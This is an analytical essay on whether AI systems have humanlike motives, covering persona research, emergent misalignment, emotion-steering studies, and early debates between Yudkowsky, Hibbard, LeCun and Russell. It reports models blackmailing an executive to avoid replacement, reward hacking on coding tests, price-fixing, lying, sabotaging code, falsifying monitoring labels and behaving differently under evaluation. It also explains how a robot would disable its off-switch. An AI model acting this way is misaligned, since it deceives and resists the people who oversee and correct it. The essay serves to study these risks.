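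The best-known AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are language models, which developers train in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. After each guess, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer more likely next time.

Predicting text well can require a method of calculation or an understanding of people's motives, as well as grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a page that begins a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can't reliably continue without some method of multiplying. Similarly, suppose that in a story Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what each of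 them wants and knows. Marks and colleagues use the word "personas" for the characters a model learns to write in this way, which include real people, fictional people and the AI systems of science fiction.

A model that has only been pre-trained can already act as a crude assistant. Given the start of a dialogue between a person and a helpful assistant, it writes the assistant's next line. Developers then adjust the model in post-training so that it more often writes lines they prefer.

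Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think post-training mostly selects and refines a character that the model could already write. They call this idea the persona selection model, though others had it before them. They compare the language model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's story. Attributing goals to the assistant is no stranger than saying that David wants the job, even if attributing them to the language model may be a mistake.

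If this is right, it weakens the premise. A language model shares no ancestors with us, but it has learned from billions of sentences that people produced. Human text may therefore be the connection that an indifferent process needs to serve human wishes. A program like Agent Smith could also learn the pattern of disgusted behaviour from novels and film scripts, whether or not it felt anything.

A friendly manner is poor evidence of humanlike motives, because developers train for it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly. Traits that developers didn't ask for are better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red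 tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. The examples are anecdotes, but it's hard to see why a developer would have trained for any of these behaviors.

### What models learned from bad code

Betley and colleagues (2025) took models that already behaved well and trained them further on conversations in which the assistant wrote code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, reports that the models then gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. According to Marks and colleagues, models with this training expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call the result emergent misalignment, where misalignment means goals or behaviour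 that conflict with what the developers intended.

Neither the extra training nor the insecure code was enough to cause this by itself. Models trained on secure code stayed as they were, and the effect disappeared when the conversations presented the insecure code as educational.

The persona selection model explains this pattern. It predicts the effect of a training example by considering what sort of person would give that answer. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless, whereas someone who writes the same code for a lesson is a teacher. Other researchers got a similar result by changing the user's request to explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play.

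The same question applies to traits that are neither good nor bad. A model trained to use archaic names for birds gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s, when someone who used those names might have been alive.

The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests a simpler explanation, that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. The model would then be losing good habits rather than acquiring a bad character. The comparisons are evidence that erosion isn't the full explanation, because the educational examples also contained insecure code but did no such damage.

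Researchers have also looked for the bad character inside the models. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into patterns, or features, that often correspond to recognisable ideas. They can then "steer" the model by strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied this method to GPT-4o. According to Marks and colleagues, the feature with the most control over the misbehaviour, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents.

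In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open models and found evidence for both explanations. Bad training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and it weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. But erosion alone wouldn't predict the effects of steering. Steering single features in well-behaved models, without any bad training, produced misaligned behaviour up to 62% of the time, and steering misbehaving models the other way returned them almost to normal.

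Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. This association doesn't show that the stories created the features. Tice and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing cause by changing the text used to pre-train a model. According to Marks and colleagues, the resulting assistant behaved worse when a larger share of that text was about AIs behaving badly, and better when more of it was about AIs behaving well.

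Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity in a model that control traits such as sycophancy, and Marks and colleagues report that a pattern for "evil" breaks down into smaller ones for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Another study found a direction in models' activity that separates the assistant from other characters. Helpful professionals are near the assistant's end of it, and the direction already exists in models without post-training.

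This is good evidence that human ideas of character help explain what models do, but weaker evidence that human intuition can predict it. Marks and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as surprising, so people evidently did not expect it, however natural it seems afterwards. Someone who had only imagined herself in the model's place would have been unlikely to guess that training on a few thousand lines of bad code would make her want to rule the world. It would have been more useful to ask what the code suggested about its author, but she could have asked that only if she knew how the model was made.

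### Patterns that work like emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write, for each of 171 emotion words, 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions to get a characteristic pattern for each one.

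The patterns changed with the meaning of a situation. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol and asked for advice, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern grew weaker.

These emotion patterns also affected what the model chose. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and converted the results to Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583. They then strengthened a pattern while the model processed half of the activities. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered them by 303. On the usual chess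 scale, a 212-point gain means that an activity the model had chosen half the time over another would be chosen about 77% of the time.

The experiments on behaviour are harder to explain away than a model's treating a blissful description as a recommendation, which a sceptic could say any good model of language will do. In one experiment, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which summarises the study, reports that an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does.

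| Change to the emotion pattern | Effect on the early version |
|---|---|
| More "desperate" | More blackmail |
| More "calm" | Less blackmail |
| Less "nervous" | More blackmail |
| Moderately more "angry" | More blackmail |
| Much more "angry" | Told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its own leverage |

The behavior in the last row is the most humanlike. An agent that cared only about avoiding replacement would have kept the secret to bargain with. This agent gave it away, much as furious people often ruin their own plans.

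The resemblance has limits. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood in the model. The patterns follow whatever emotion is relevant to the current passage, so if Claude breaks off to write about a grieving widow, they track the widow's emotions. The model can still recover earlier emotions from the conversation, but this differs from how people stay upset, so intuitions about how long people hold grudges may not carry over. The researchers also stress that their results don't show that the model feels anything.

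### Chasing a score

Training can also produce skilful behaviour without human examples. Marks and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which networks became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go without seeing any human games. The networks learned by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Marks and colleagues accept that whatever drives such a system can't come from a human character. Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models, for example by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests. A modern assistant has learned from both human text and rewards, and the dispute is about how much of its behaviour comes from each.

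Cheating on tests could reflect either score-chasing or a humanlike motive. Anthropic asked Claude to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first answer was correct but too slow. It then worked out that the lists used in the tests shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed without solving the general problem. Strengthening the model's internal representation of "desperate" made this kind of cheating more common, sometimes with reasoning that read as composed. A programmer with an unreasonable deadline might do the same. But Wade's beetles would also lead one to expect the cheating, since selecting for passed tests favors any method that passes them.

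In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an experiment using the company's real training environments. Researchers told Claude not to cheat but left it able to, and it cheated. According to Amodei, it then decided it must be a "bad person" and took up various other destructive behaviours. The researchers solved the problem by changing the instruction to invite Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the environments.

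A system that had learned only to collect points would have had no reason to behave differently elsewhere after the new instruction, since the same acts earned the same reward. Another possible explanation is that Claude had simply learned to disobey under the old instruction, and that character played no part. That would account for some of the bad behaviour, but it fits the insecure code case less well, because the users there had not forbidden anything. Still, the idea of a character explains only what followed the cheating, and the reward is enough to explain the cheating itself.

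Rewards in training could also give a system an aim that none of its characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine developers training a model to keep users talking. The model might learn to switch characters until it found one that held the user's attention. Each character could be sincere while the system as a whole pursued engagement.

They construct a similar case for deception. Suppose a model can write Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write an Alice who lies. But it might instead switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob really doesn't know. Someone who checked only whether the character was honest would find nothing wrong. This is only a thought experiment, but it shows how anthropomorphic reasoning could describe every character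 correctly and still be wrong about the system that writes them.

### Behaviour that fits no character

Language models make mistakes that no person of similar ability would make. Some have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out privately that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself and apologised. Other models stop following their safety training when a prompt contains certain strings of near-gibberish, which would not affect a person that way.

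Marks and colleagues treat these as failures of execution. An author who thinks water boils at 50°C will pass the mistake on to her characters, however well she understands their personalities. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic errors, but it makes the theory too easy to defend, because any behavior unlike a person's can be called a bug. To their credit, they say the theory would be undermined by text that does some job other than portraying the character, such as coded messages to readers that an author hides in a character's lines.

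In one experiment, researchers wrote an unfinished line of dialogue for a user who is about to flip a coin. Heads means the assistant will get a task it likes, and tails means one it strongly dislikes. Continuing the user's line, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it consistently favoured the outcome the assistant would prefer, while the same model before post-training gave each side about an even chance.

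So the assistant's preferences affected a line the assistant wasn't speaking. Perhaps the underlying model has come to have preferences of its own, or perhaps the assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think their evidence can settle which. They also note that their tools may be better at finding features the model learned from human text than those it developed later. If so, the evidence will make models look more humanlike than they are.

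### Humanlike and unkind

Even if models inherit their motives from people, this does not clearly support optimism, because people write about fraud and revenge as well as kindness. When researchers put Claude Opus 4.6 in charge of a simulated business and told it to maximise profits, it fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, presents four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. A person might do any one of these things, but someone who assists fraud is unlikely to also help a whistleblower.

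The text that models learn from also includes fictional AIs. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it by saying the goal was to make paperclips. They think it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this. More likely, the model gave the assistant this goal because the assistant is an AI, and AIs have goals like this in stories about AI takeover. Making paperclips is the stock example of an alien motive, and it has become part of the human text from which models learn how an AI behaves.

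Amodei worries that science fiction about rebellious machines could lead a model to expect itself to rebel. A model might also take moral ideas to extremes and decide, for example, that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals. Or it could develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person. He suggests that power-seeking, which critics usually derive from instrumental convergence, might instead be a personality trait, as in people who enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind. He points out that most children learn not to harm others, yet some still grow up to do terrible harm.

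An optimist who predicts an AI's motives by imagining herself in its place makes a mistake even if the AI is thoroughly humanlike, because she is only one of the people it could resemble. The people who wrote the training text range from the very good to the dishonest, and which of them the assistant resembles depends on how it is trained.

Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* offers a better argument for hope, which is that the processes that make large models competent also seem to give them strong tendencies to behave in ways people would consider normal. If so, more capable models should also behave better. Yudkowsky's diagnosis doesn't apply to this argument, which relies on how training works and not on what anyone would do in the model's place. Emergent misalignment is a stronger objection. Even if normal behaviour is the default, a model that has learned what decent people do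 has also learned what villains do, and a modest amount of further training can make it behave like one.

### What Amodei and Yudkowsky expect

Amodei rejects the view that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. He thinks it rests on a hidden assumption that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. In practice, he writes, researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex, with a wide range of humanlike motivations from pre-training. He concludes that disaster is neither inevitable nor even probable "from first principles", though he considers it a real risk.

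The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, calls this a straw man, because power is useful to an agent whether it has one goal or many. In the comments, a reader quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the number of things a superintelligence wants has "zero relevance". His paperclip-maker has a single goal only to keep the explanation simple. Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky are right that instrumental convergence doesn't require a single goal. But Mowshowitz also claims that an AI guided by virtues or rules would conclude that it should grow more powerful, unless its designers had made it rather stupid. That seems too quick, since plenty of intelligent people with a conscience turn down power.

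His point about the future is stronger. He accepts that today's models are best understood as psychologically complex, but he thinks this complexity is a way of coping with limited ability and will disappear as models become more capable. He says the same happens to people who become sufficiently advanced in some field.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that learning to predict people doesn't make a system humanlike inside. The book's online supplement illustrates the gap between behaviour and inner workings with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. In 1996 it sacrificed a pawn against Garry Kasparov, the world champion, who called the move "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had found it by searching vast numbers of positions, with no intuitive feel for pawns and no desire to win.

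The example shows that humanlike output is not proof of humanlike machinery. It is less persuasive about language models, because researchers have found patterns for malice and desperation inside them, and adjusting these patterns changes the models' behaviour. But a model needs an accurate idea of desperation to write about desperate people, and it can have that idea without having the motive. The steering experiments show that the idea influences what the assistant does when the model writes the assistant's lines, but they can't rule out aims elsewhere in the model.

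*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, gives a more general reason to doubt that humanlike drives will last. Curiosity is useful because it leads us to learn things, but an AI could instead estimate how valuable a piece of information would be. It would investigate a strange noise but not check whether its hand was still attached to its wrist, and it wouldn't need to enjoy investigating. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could likewise do without most human emotions and values, and would not come to care about them if they "didn't start out with some seed of care for them."

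An AI that learned from human text may well have started with a seed of humanlike motives, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models might end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans do. They add that an AI with a basic drive towards curiosity might still replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. But by their own reasoning, an agent judges a change to itself by what it currently wants, so one that valued its curiosity would keep it. They also distinguish having a drive from approving of it, so much depends on whether models learn only our impulses from the text or also our habit of approving of some of them.

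The two sides disagree about at least one case that researchers could test soon. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that AIs will turn on humanity because we made them work hard without pay, since that idea assumes humanlike emotions without an argument. Marks and colleagues think something similar could happen. If the assistant believes that people have mistreated it, the model may portray it as resentful, and a resentful assistant might sabotage its developer. They haven't seen Claude Opus 4.6 express resentment towards Anthropic, although it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product. Researchers could train copies of one model on different accounts of how its developer treats it, then compare how often each copy sabotages its work. If sabotage rose with the mistreatment described, as it might among people, the persona selection model would have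 passed a hard test. If it didn't, or if it rose for reasons that made no sense in a human character, Yudkowsky and Soares would seem more likely to be right.

The larger disagreement is about what happens as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues report that, in their experience, the persona selection model did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could become much less useful. The evidence on how much post-training adds is mixed. One study found that language models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers through post-training, while another found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

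An impression that a theory still works is a weak test of it, especially when the impression comes from the people who proposed the theory. Forecasters could instead write down, before each new model appears, what someone with the assistant's supposed character would do in various unusual situations. If their accuracy fell as reinforcement learning increased, that would support Mowshowitz's prediction. If their accuracy did not fall, Amodei's view would become more credible, although Yudkowsky and Soares could still say that their argument concerns systems far more capable than these.

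The forecasters would have to check some of their answers outside the laboratory. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. A model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal activity to make it act as if nobody was evaluating it.

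## The written record: were fears of hostile AI diagnosed too?

Someone who expects an AI to take revenge on its makers may be imagining a person, just like someone who expects it to love them. Critics of Yudkowsky's diagnosis can therefore easily object that if expecting a kind AI is projection, so is expecting a vengeful or power-hungry one, yet he accused only the optimists. Anyone can check his texts to see whether he accused only them, which is a separate question from whether his own picture of a dangerous AI is a projection.

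### A punch in the nose

The earliest text, Yudkowsky's 2001 design document *Creating Friendly AI*, is mostly about fears of hostile AI. Yudkowsky calls anthropomorphic thinking "the curse of futurists", and his first example is the expectation that an AI will strike back when attacked.

A person who is punched in the nose makes fists before she has thought about it. Yudkowsky suggests that a young AI without that reflex might conclude only that it shouldn't stand there next time. Once it knew enough about people to see that the punch was deliberate, it could try to block the next one, change the attacker's mind, or remove the motive for the attack. It might politely ask the attacker to stop wanting to hit it. Hitting back isn't an obvious idea, because its only direct effect is to hurt someone, which the AI has no reason to want.

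The AI might not realise it was the target. Suppose it controls a city's traffic and needs 512 GB of memory to do so, and a man who hates it pulls out 1 GB. The AI can see that its traffic model will get worse, but it has no particular reason to think the man wanted to injure "the AI" rather than the memory or the traffic.

People hit back because it makes others less likely to hit them. An AI could learn this from game theory, but Yudkowsky doubts that hitting back would be worthwhile for it, since a crowd that saw a machine punch a human would want the machine destroyed. He would rather the programmers let the crowd see that the AI won't retaliate, and then have a programmer punch the attacker.

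Yudkowsky says he kept having the same conversation about whether an AI would retaliate, and he presents it as a dialogue with "Somebody". Somebody grants that an AI has no instinct for retaliation but thinks it will notice that retaliation is useful and give itself the instinct, because instincts are faster. Yudkowsky replies that people need instincts because their neurons fire only about 200 times a second, which leaves little time to reason in a fight. A processor that runs at two billion steps a second would save perhaps 0.01% to 1% of its reaction time by turning the decision into a reflex, but it would then hit back even when that damaged its other goals. An AI that cared about those goals would therefore keep deciding case by case.

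This is a good argument about an AI with explicit goals that redesigns itself only when a calculation favours the change. Language models don't develop that way, but Yudkowsky allowed for something like them in a footnote. He wrote that a fairly stupid AI could quickly retrieve the idea of punching back from its memories of human literature, but that it might just as easily try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse him of not loving it any more. The version of Claude that blackmailed an executive, or ruined its own leverage when researchers made it angrier, resembles the AI in the footnote more than the one in the main argument.

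### Selfish and rebellious machines

Yudkowsky traces retaliation to a more general human trait, having goals centred on oneself. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so each person's goals refer to an "I". He sees no reason why a designed mind should have goals like this. He suggests that if you pointed at a young AI and said "Look at that!", it would turn round to see what was behind it. An AI would often have to protect or improve its own parts to get its work done, but that wouldn't make it care about itself. He compares this to his computer, which he needs for many of his plans but doesn't value for its own sake.

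He was answering pessimists who had told him that Friendly AI couldn't work because any superintelligence would rationally maximise its own pleasure and minimise its own pain. In his view, pain evolved to correct creatures that couldn't reason about their mistakes. An AI that slipped on a banana peel wouldn't need to suffer, because it could work out that it had been distracted and give more weight to the parts of its mind that had suggested looking at the floor.

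Yudkowsky agreed with these pessimists that nobody could keep a selfish superintelligence enslaved. But he thought a designer would have to add selfishness, and he called the absence of selfishness the foundation on which Friendly AI rests.

Yudkowsky is harshest about the fear of rebellion, and finds the idea of an AI with a hidden, burning resentment "outright silly". Humans evolved to resent low status and to overthrow chiefs when they could, because standing in the tribe affected who got food and mates. Yudkowsky guarantees that even an AI trying to exterminate humanity won't make speeches about how humans, like the dinosaurs, have become obsolete.

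He does not rule out the extermination. In another footnote he describes an AI that starts running over pedestrians to speed up traffic, because it has never occurred to the AI that this is bad. He writes that Hollywood has trained people to worry about the wrong things, not that they have nothing to worry about.

So the objection fails for 2001. Yudkowsky was accusing fearful people of projection, and he was doing it to defend a hopeful project.

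### Friendship as a bargain

In the same document, Yudkowsky criticizes the hope that AIs will treat us well if we treat them well. He accepts that any sufficiently intelligent AI would see the advantage of getting along with others who could help or hurt it, even if its ultimate goal is a 200-foot cheesecake or the end of humanity. But the advantage disappears once the AI is too powerful to need us.

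Human friends stay loyal even when they have nothing to gain. Yudkowsky suggested that evolution favoured this partly because people prefer allies who won't desert them. An AI would be loyal in this way only if its programmers made it so, which he thought would be no easier than making it unconditionally friendly. An AI that merely honoured a bargain might "pension us off" with 1% of the galaxy and keep the rest.

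He therefore treats the hope as he treats the fear of rebellion. In each case, someone has taken an emotion with a human history and assumed that any mind would have it. He gives the hope much less space and doesn't make fun of it. In passing, he mentions people who believe romantic love is the meaning of life and find reasons why every AI will fall in love.

### Giant cheesecakes and robot armies

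By 2006 Yudkowsky had named a related mistake the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake". A superintelligence could make a cheesecake the size of a city, but it won't fill the future with giant cheesecakes unless it wants to. In the draft of his chapter on AI risk, he finds this fallacy in both hopes and fears about AI. One person argues that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity, so we shouldn't build it. Another argues that it could develop treatments that save millions of lives, so we should. A third expects AI to do every job better than we can and leave us to starve or watch television. All three assume that the AI will choose to do what it can do.

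Yudkowsky then partly applies the criticism to himself. He says that dividing a mind into what it can do and what it wants is useful, but that it is also a human way of looking at minds.

The chapter's illustrations of anthropomorphism, the alien on the magazine cover and Agent Smith, are both villains. Yudkowsky criticises storytellers equally for announcing that AIs will attack with "marching robot armies" and for announcing that they will cure cancer. But his advice is aimed at optimists. He strongly urges readers not to start thinking up reasons why a generic optimization process would be friendly, and he reminds them of the biologists who expected natural selection to be nice, though he adds that natural selection doesn't hate you. The imbalance fits his worry about overconfident AI builders.

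### Bill Hibbard's loving machines

The chapter names one real optimist, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In his 2001 article *Super-Intelligent Machines*, he proposed giving machines an innate emotion of unconditional love for all humans. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their values, and the more intelligent machines would learn to predict what would make people happy.

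Yudkowsky had attacked the idea on a mailing list by May 2003. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes his objection and then answers it. Yudkowsky wrote that a drug keeping everybody euphoric would satisfy such a machine, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. He added that the design would appear to work until the machine had the power to replace us with mannequins.

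In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with smiley faces, asking whether Hibbard's superintelligence would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of them. He connected this with a story about a neural network that was trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

The day after Yudkowsky circulated the drafts, Hibbard (2006) objected in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers* that he had never proposed using a network like the Army's. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do, and tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool them. He also said that Yudkowsky was criticising an old version of the idea. In a 2004 paper, Hibbard had replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning who is human and who is happy, guided by the agreement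 of the people it currently recognises.

Hibbard later sharpened the second complaint in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), arguing that Yudkowsky assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. He called these assumptions contradictory and accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

The assumptions don't contradict each other, at least for the 2001 design. In that design, the recogniser comes from relatively simple machines, and a much more intelligent system then pursues whatever the recogniser rewards. That system could know that a smiley face isn't a person and still make smiley faces, because its goal is the reward. The 2004 version is harder to fault on this ground, but it relies on the agreement of the people the machine currently recognises, so an early mistake about who counts as a person could confirm itself.

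Yudkowsky (2006) gave a different answer in the same thread the next day. The AI doesn't inspect its code and reject it for doing the wrong thing, he wrote, because the AI is the code. Early on, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Once it can, the number of faces outweighs people's frowns. He thought Hibbard was measuring stupidity by distance from what humans want, and that a result seems foolish to us because we use our own intelligence to look for results we like.

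In this last remark, Yudkowsky used the argument of the August 2008 essay two years early, against a real person. But it describes only part of what Hibbard believed. Hibbard proposed a way of making a machine kind, rather than expecting it to be kind because he would be in its place. The chapter therefore classes his idea as a technical failure, which means misunderstanding how your own program works. He may have been projecting when he assumed that a clever machine would interpret "happiness" as he did, but critics had to judge the rest of his proposal as engineering.

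Hibbard (2006) fairly complained in his second reply that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem and was relying on primitive systems that "fail trivially". Later experience gives Yudkowsky more support. Language models are far from primitive, yet they cheat on coding tests, and odd strings of text can make them drop their safety training. In the post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky returned to Hibbard's claim and pointed out that it is trivial to tell that two photographs are different, but hard to judge a new photograph from a set of examples the way the programmers intended.

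In the same exchange, Yudkowsky explained why he used Hibbard as the example. The book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, but most of those who had made similar mistakes had made them in conversation or on email lists, and he didn't think it fair to hold a quick email to the standard of a journal article. Hibbard had published his proposal in a journal. His being the only optimist named in the chapter is therefore little evidence of how common such optimism was. The pessimist of 2001 is identified only as "Somebody", perhaps for the same reason.

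Yudkowsky also criticised himself, telling Hibbard that he had been stuck for some years in the habit of measuring stupidity by human wishes, and that *Creating Friendly AI* was "a legitimate example of what not to do". One passage in it looks like Hibbard's argument. A sceptic imagines an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and turns the solar system into computers to do it. Yudkowsky answered in 2001 that the story works because everyone in the audience can tell that this is unfriendly. He wrote that if someone could construct an AI that fully understood how we make such judgments, there might be no need to compromise on the design.

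### Arguments "for our side"

In their 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject arguments that treat an AI as a human or as a stereotypical machine, "even when the argument is 'for our side'", meaning the side that expects disaster.

Their example of the first kind is the claim that AIs will avenge their unpaid work. Their example of the second is an AI that carries on with its task like a runaway lawnmower and wipes out humanity without knowing that people would have minded. They say a sufficiently capable AI would know exactly what its operators meant, but they worry that it won't care. They call the lawnmower argument invalid even if its conclusion is correct.

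That second example is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2001 example of a traffic controller that ran people over because it did not know this was bad. He could answer that a traffic controller needn't be a superintelligence. Still, the later example replaces an ignorant machine with an indifferent one.

Yudkowsky and Soares lose little by rejecting these two arguments, since they believe they have better ones for the same conclusion. Giving up an argument that their case needed would be a harder test of their fairness. But the supplement does refute the idea that they notice projection only in people who disagree with them, since none of its examples is of somebody who expects a kind AI.

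| Text | Date | Expectation criticised | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* | 2001 | Hostile: the AI will strike back, look after itself first, or rebel | These traits evolved in competing social animals |
| Same document | 2001 | Friendly: the AI will repay good treatment | The bargain ends when the AI no longer needs us |
| Yudkowsky's objection, quoted by Hibbard | 2003 | Friendly: a machine that values signs of happiness will make people happy | Drugs or tiny mannequins would satisfy it |
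| Yudkowsky, draft chapter | 2006 | Both: the AI will destroy us, or cure us, because it can | Ability doesn't imply motive |
| Same chapter, as Hibbard quotes it | 2006 | Friendly: Hibbard's loving machines | The machine might prefer molecular smiley faces |
| *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, on Read the Sequences | 2008 | Friendly: a nonhuman process will do what we would choose | It ranks the options by a different standard |
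| Supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* | 2025 | Hostile: the AI will avenge its unpaid work, or destroy us without understanding | An AI need have neither human emotions nor a lawnmower's ignorance |

### Pinker, Zador and LeCun

Other writers have used the same diagnosis to argue that AI is less dangerous than people fear. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that stories of AI takeover project the psychology of an aggressive, dominant male onto intelligence in general. He found it telling that people who predict a takeover rarely imagine an AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to conquer anyone.

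In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar case in "Don't Fear the Terminator", published in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, which evolved in social animals because high rank helped them survive and reproduce. An AI has no such history, so in their view it won't want to rule us, however intelligent it becomes, unless somebody gives it that desire.

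Zador and LeCun's argument is almost the same as the one Yudkowsky made about rebellion in 2001, and it removes one reason to expect an AI to attack people, a lust for power. Zador and LeCun take this as a reason to worry much less about a takeover, whereas Yudkowsky thought people had been worrying about the wrong danger. The argument lowers the total risk only by the share that came from a lust for power, and Yudkowsky thought none of it did.

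### Danger without a lust for power

The usual reply to Zador and LeCun is instrumental convergence, which the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives". He argued that a robot built only to play chess would, without careful design, resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anybody's safety. It would do this without any wish to rule, because it can't win games when it is off and more computing power would help it win more of them.

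Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the point to LeCun in a public exchange in 2019, using a robot sent to fetch coffee. Some invented numbers show how it works. The robot scores 1 point for delivering the coffee, and there is a 2% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.98 points. If it can disable the switch for nothing, it can expect 1 point, so it will. In general, if p is the chance of being switched off and c is what it costs the robot to prevent this, the robot will prevent it whenever

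p > c

The robot needs no fear of death and no dislike of the person with her hand on the switch.

LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. In the example, the designer could take away 0.1 points for touching the switch. That penalty would outweigh the 2% risk, so the robot would leave the switch alone. The reply has force, because it shows that convergent behaviour depends on the details of the goal and isn't a law about intelligent beings. But the robot might lock the door instead, or talk the person out of it, and the penalty covers neither. The designer has to describe everything she wants to prevent in terms that a clever machine won't satisfy in some unwanted way. Hibbard and Yudkowsky had been arguing about the same difficulty.

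People who accept the argument about means may still expect an indifferent AI to leave us alone, since it would have no particular reason to kill us. The post *But why would the AI kill us* responds to this hope, beginning with the energy stored in living things. An AI could use that energy for its own purposes, just as animals eat plants without hating them. The strength of this argument depends on how much the AI wants and how easily it could get the same energy elsewhere.

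Instrumental reasoning can also favour friendly behaviour. As Yudkowsky noted in 2001, an AI that is roughly our equal has good reasons to cooperate with us, whatever its final goal, for as long as we can help or hurt it. So the argument gives us reason to expect trouble only once the AI is much more powerful than we are or has found a way to make us unable to resist. Zador and LeCun could accept this and reply that engineers will have plenty of time to correct their machines before then.

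### From 2001 to 2008

Yudkowsky's emphasis did shift between these dates. In 2001 he devoted about thirty pages to humanlike assumptions about AI, most of which made it selfish, resentful or hostile. When he circulated the 2006 drafts, he called the AI chapter the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to change their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it. Newcomers who followed the new links would find the robot armies and the cheesecakes, but not the long discussion of retaliation. By August 2008 he was writing specifically about optimism, and his main examples were hopeful forecasts that failed.

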